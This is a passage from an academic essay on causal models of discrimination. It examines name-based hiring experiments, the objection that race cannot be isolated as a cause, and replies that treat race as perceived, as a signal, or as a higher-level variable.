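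One applicant could rarely win a case with an average like this. Suppose no one would lose a callback by having a white name. Then a third of the callbacks to white names in the 2004 experiment depended on the name. But in the third row of the table, employers reject 80 of every 100 résumés with Black names and would have called back 10 of those 80 under white names. The probability of necessity for a rejected Black applicant is therefore only 12.5%. When white names get 50% more callbacks than Black names, this probability exceeds 50% only if employers call back more than half of the applicants with Black names.

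Strictly speaking, the experiment shows that employers prefer the name Greg to the name Jamal. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) compares this with an imaginary experiment in which employers prefer applicants named Katie to those named Claire. The name would cause that gap too, but nobody would call it discrimination, because Claires are not a social group. The results for Greg and Jamal are evidence about race only because of what employers already associate with the two names.

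### The objection

Kohler-Hausmann raised the objection against legal and social-scientific tests of discrimination, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied it to causal graphs. It has five steps:

1. A model that gives race a direct effect treats race and each of its supposed effects as separate, so that an analyst can change one and leave the rest as they are. This property is called modularity.
2. Race and sex are social statuses. Having one partly means belonging to a group whose members tend to have certain schools, neighbourhoods or careers, and whom other people treat accordingly.
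3. Those facts therefore help to make up the status, and are not separate effects of it.
4. If we change what makes up a status, we change the status. No intervention can change race alone, so there is no neutral line between its direct and indirect effects.
5. Analysts who draw the line anyway are deciding which differences between groups an employer may act on, which is a moral judgement.

The argument relies on the difference between causing something and constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later. A water molecule consists of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, rather than being caused by them in this way, so if we remove one of the hydrogen atoms, it is no longer water.

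Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is religion. A graph could show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing that the pope is infallible. An analyst could imagine sending all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays without changing the rest of the graph. But a religion whose members all did this would not be Catholicism as we know it, and we would have no reason to expect employers to treat its members as they treat Catholics now. They think the Berkeley graph has the same problem, because using it requires assuming that being a woman would mean the same thing in a world where women chose mathematics as often as men.

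A second example, about moral judgement, is an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but attached earlobes have no social significance outside that office. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, and employers thought them unsuited to it, we would start to see earlobe discrimination as a serious wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the direct arrow from sex to admission matters because of the other things that sex affects. An analyst who excludes those other effects to isolate a pure direct effect also removes the reason for caring about it.

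Kohler-Hausmann therefore calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts, such as chivalry, that both describe an act and judge it. To apply the concept, we need to know how a society sorts people into races and have a view about what is fair given that sorting.

The objection damages some of Pearl's quantities more than others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can reject the pope without changing Catholicism. Similarly, a researcher who puts "Jamal" on one résumé does not change what the name suggests to employers, and a name experiment needs only small changes of this kind. Estimating how many women Berkeley would have admitted if they had all chosen departments as men did requires supposing a much larger change. Departments with many more women might have treated them differently, and the 1973 records cannot show how.

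The claim that a fact helps make up a status such as race or sex is also more plausible for some facts than for others. Anna's experience is easy to separate from her sex, but neighbourhood is harder to separate from race in a country with a history of segregation.

### Race as the employer perceives it

James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that the cause in such studies is the decision-maker's perception of race. On their account, the employer infers race from the name, and the researcher changes that perception by changing the name, without changing anything about the applicant. This fits the name experiment well because fictitious applicants have no actual race to change.

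Weinberger objects that their account depends on who made the decision and when that person first perceived the applicant's race, whereas a researcher who counts callbacks does not need to know how many people read the résumé. This seems minor, since it would be enough that somebody at the firm thought the applicant was Black. A better objection is that perceived race cannot simply replace race in Pearl's hiring graph, because an employer's perception may explain a rejection but not the qualifications that the applicant gained years earlier. The proposal therefore works for the direct effect but not for the indirect one.

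In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) cite studies in which typically Black names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records as well as race. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who controls for them removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure. If they are separate from it, failing to control for them exaggerates the effect. Researchers who accept that these beliefs come with race but control for them anyway are relying on an unstated view about which reactions to race are wrong.

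Suppose an employer calls back 30% of Gregs and 20% of Jamals. When every résumé states that the applicant has no criminal record, the rates become 32% and 26%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6 because the employer had suspected more of the Jamals of having a record. A researcher who reports only the 6 points as discrimination has decided not to count that suspicion. Under the question in Carson's case, the answer for applicants whose résumés didn't mention criminal records is 10 points, because another 10 in every 100 Jamals would have had a callback with a white name and the same résumé, whatever the employer assumed about them.

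The 2024 article also argues that identical words do not make two people identical to the reader. If a prosecutor expects Black defendants to have been arrested before, a file with no earlier arrests is surprising for a Black defendant and ordinary for a white one. The usual formula for the effect of perceived race holds the file, x, fixed:

E[Y(Black, x) − Y(white, x)]

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace x with the file as the reader understands it for a person of each race. In simplified notation:

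E[Y(Black, x_Black) − Y(white, x_white)]

The second formula better describes what happens in the reader's mind, but the experiment and its result are the same under both formulas. If employers read the same work history less generously under a Black name, race has affected the decision, and the gap in callbacks already includes that effect. The article does refute the assumption that matching the résumés makes the applicants alike in every way that matters except race.

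### A component of race or a signal of it

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks". A researcher cannot change the whole bundle but can change one stick, such as a name, and measure the result. Their proposal answers the objection while accepting its premise that social facts help to make up race.

Weinberger replies that the bundle view cannot explain why researchers choose the names they do. Maurice and Jerome, which Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped, seem to belong in the bundle as much as Jamal does, but employers might have treated an applicant named Jerome much like one named Greg. The experiment depends less on whether a name is part of race than on whether employers can infer the applicant's race from it.

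Weinberger therefore treats the name as a signal. Let C be the applicant's race, S the name and Y the callback. The researcher leaves C alone and sets S to a name that the applicant might plausibly have had if C had been different. If race can affect the callback only through the name, its effect is:

E(Y | do(S = typically Black name)) − E(Y | do(S = typically white name))

In Pearl's terms, this is the effect along the path race → name → callback. The idea also covers experiments in which nobody changes a name. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the race of drivers whom police stopped in daylight and after dark. If officers cannot see a driver's race at night, a larger racial disparity by day is evidence that race affected which cars they stopped.

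Weinberger argues that there can be signals of race even if society created the category, and he compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society decided that an original is worth far more than a nearly perfect forgery, but a buyer still wants to know whether the painting really is an original. A researcher who cannot turn a forgery into an original could still measure the effect of authenticity on price by changing what the catalogue says about the painting.

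If a signal of race matters only because it tracks a person's actual race, an employer who rejects a white man in the mistaken belief that he is Black may not have discriminated against him by race. Weinberger admits that this is controversial and treats such mistakes as exceptions. Greiner and Rubin's account handles them better because it is based on the race the employer perceives, whether or not the perception is correct.

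Signals become much harder to isolate when people meet in person. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a male actor as Hillary Clinton and a female actor as Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. It is unclear whether this means Clinton's sex had not hurt her, because people react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, and perhaps also stood or spoken differently. Weinberger accepts that the question of what sex caused has no clear answer when the list of signals is open-ended.

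A résumé has only a few lines, so this problem is much smaller. Mossé and colleagues still object that Weinberger has to treat names, universities and neighbourhoods as signals, which leaves race itself as little more than appearance and ancestry. That is a fair criticism of his account as a theory of race, but for the name experiment it is enough that a researcher can change the name without changing the rest of the page.

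Weinberger also concedes that changing a signal cannot separate race from class. Employers may associate "Jamal" with poverty as well as with being Black. Researchers could test this by including white names typical of poor families. If résumés with those names got as few callbacks as Jamal's, race would be a less likely explanation. If they got about as many as Greg's, class alone could not explain the gap. But this test would not satisfy someone who thinks that a lower class position is part of what race means in the United States.

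### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé and colleagues accept that social facts may help to make up race, but still model race as a cause. They compare race to colour. A bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red. But "red" and "crimson" cannot be separate variables in one causal model, because nobody can turn a crimson thing blue and keep it crimson. The objection to treating race as a cause arises in the same way, when an analyst puts race in the same model as the facts that make it up.

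Their solution is to use two models. The lower-level model contains detailed facts, such as an applicant's name, appearance, family history and education, and the higher-level model contains race. A rule called an alignment assigns a race to each combination of facts, just as crimson and scarlet both count as red. The higher-level model is a good summary if it is causally consistent with the lower one, which means that changing the details and then translating the result gives the same answer as changing race directly. For the name experiment, this requires:

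P(callback | do(Race = Black)) − P(callback | do(Race = white)) = P(callback | do(Résumé = Jamal's)) − P(callback | do(Résumé = Greg's))

This is a good answer to the claim that a socially constructed attribute can never be a cause in a causal model, but it does not show that the equation is true. If the bird pecked at crimson things but ignored scarlet ones, "red" would be a poor explanation of its behaviour. Similarly, an employer might react strongly to some signs that an applicant is Black and weakly to others.

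Mossé and colleagues give the example of replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, instead of replacing Greg with Jamal. If an applicant lost 10 points from the new name but 3 from the new university, "the effect of race" would not refer to a single number. (Employers may also rank the two universities differently, which would confound the comparison.) An experiment that varies only names cannot test for consistency. Researchers would have to signal race in several ways on otherwise equal résumés and see whether the effects were similar. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether any plausible alignment would pass such a test across different settings.

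The paper's other assumption is that the two résumés represent groups that employers ought to treat alike. A résumé that is ordinary for a Greg may be rare for a Jamal if few Black applicants could attend the same schools or get the same first jobs. Mossé and colleagues think the comparison can still be relevant. For instance, someone may believe that Black graduates of mostly white schools deserve the same chances as their white classmates, however few there are. They acknowledge that this is a moral assumption. They therefore reject the claim that causal models cannot represent discrimination, but agree with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that the model alone does not identify it.

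They also separate two causal questions that the objection tends to combine. The first is whether this applicant would have had a callback if he had been white, in society as it is. The second is whether he would have had one if society had made race into something different, so that a name like Jamal carried no stigma. Name experiments and the sentence from Carson's case address only the first question, while some critics of current law care more about the second.

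### Deciding what to match

None of these replies produces a measure of discrimination that is free of moral judgement, but the name experiment is good evidence without one. The names were assigned at random, so the gap shows that names changed callbacks, whatever race is. To conclude that employers discriminated by race, we have to add that they took the names as signs of race, which the survey supports, and that people with the same résumé should get the same response. Title VII has already settled the second point for race in hiring.

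The critics largely agree. Kohler-Hausmann writes that such studies "certainly can produce evidence of discrimination", though not by isolating race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they do not dispute the moral conclusions of much of this research, and their examples of it include the 2004 experiment and the 2022 study by Kline, Rose and Walters. They dispute that good experimental method alone establishes those conclusions.

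The moral assumption is hard to see when everyone shares it. As *Direct Effects* points out, researchers give Greg and Jamal the same work history but not the same favourite colour or pet. They take it for granted that a difference in work history, unlike a difference in pets, could justify different treatment.

Mossé and colleagues imagine an experiment that makes the assumption easier to see. A male and a female actor go to job interviews and give identical answers. If both wear skirts and make-up, the researcher has held clothing fixed, but only the man breaks the usual rules of dress, and an employer may reject him because of his skirt. If each dresses conventionally, both follow the rules, but clothing changes along with sex. The researcher has to decide which pair deserves equal treatment, much as the justices in Bostock had to choose a comparator.

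The choice matters most when researchers find no gap. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a 2022 study in which Johann Gaebler and colleagues compared arrest files with the same charges and number of earlier arrests. Prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates, which the researchers took as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging decisions.

Suppose the police arrest Black people twice as often as white people for the same conduct. Then a Black man with two earlier arrests has typically behaved like a white man with one. If prosecutors bring charges according to the number of arrests, race has no direct effect on charging when we hold arrests fixed, but it harms Black defendants when we hold conduct fixed. We can't determine from the charging records which comparison is fair.

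A name experiment that found no gap would also be weak evidence of fair hiring because it measures only callbacks. An employer who calls back Jamal as often as Greg may still turn him down at the interview.
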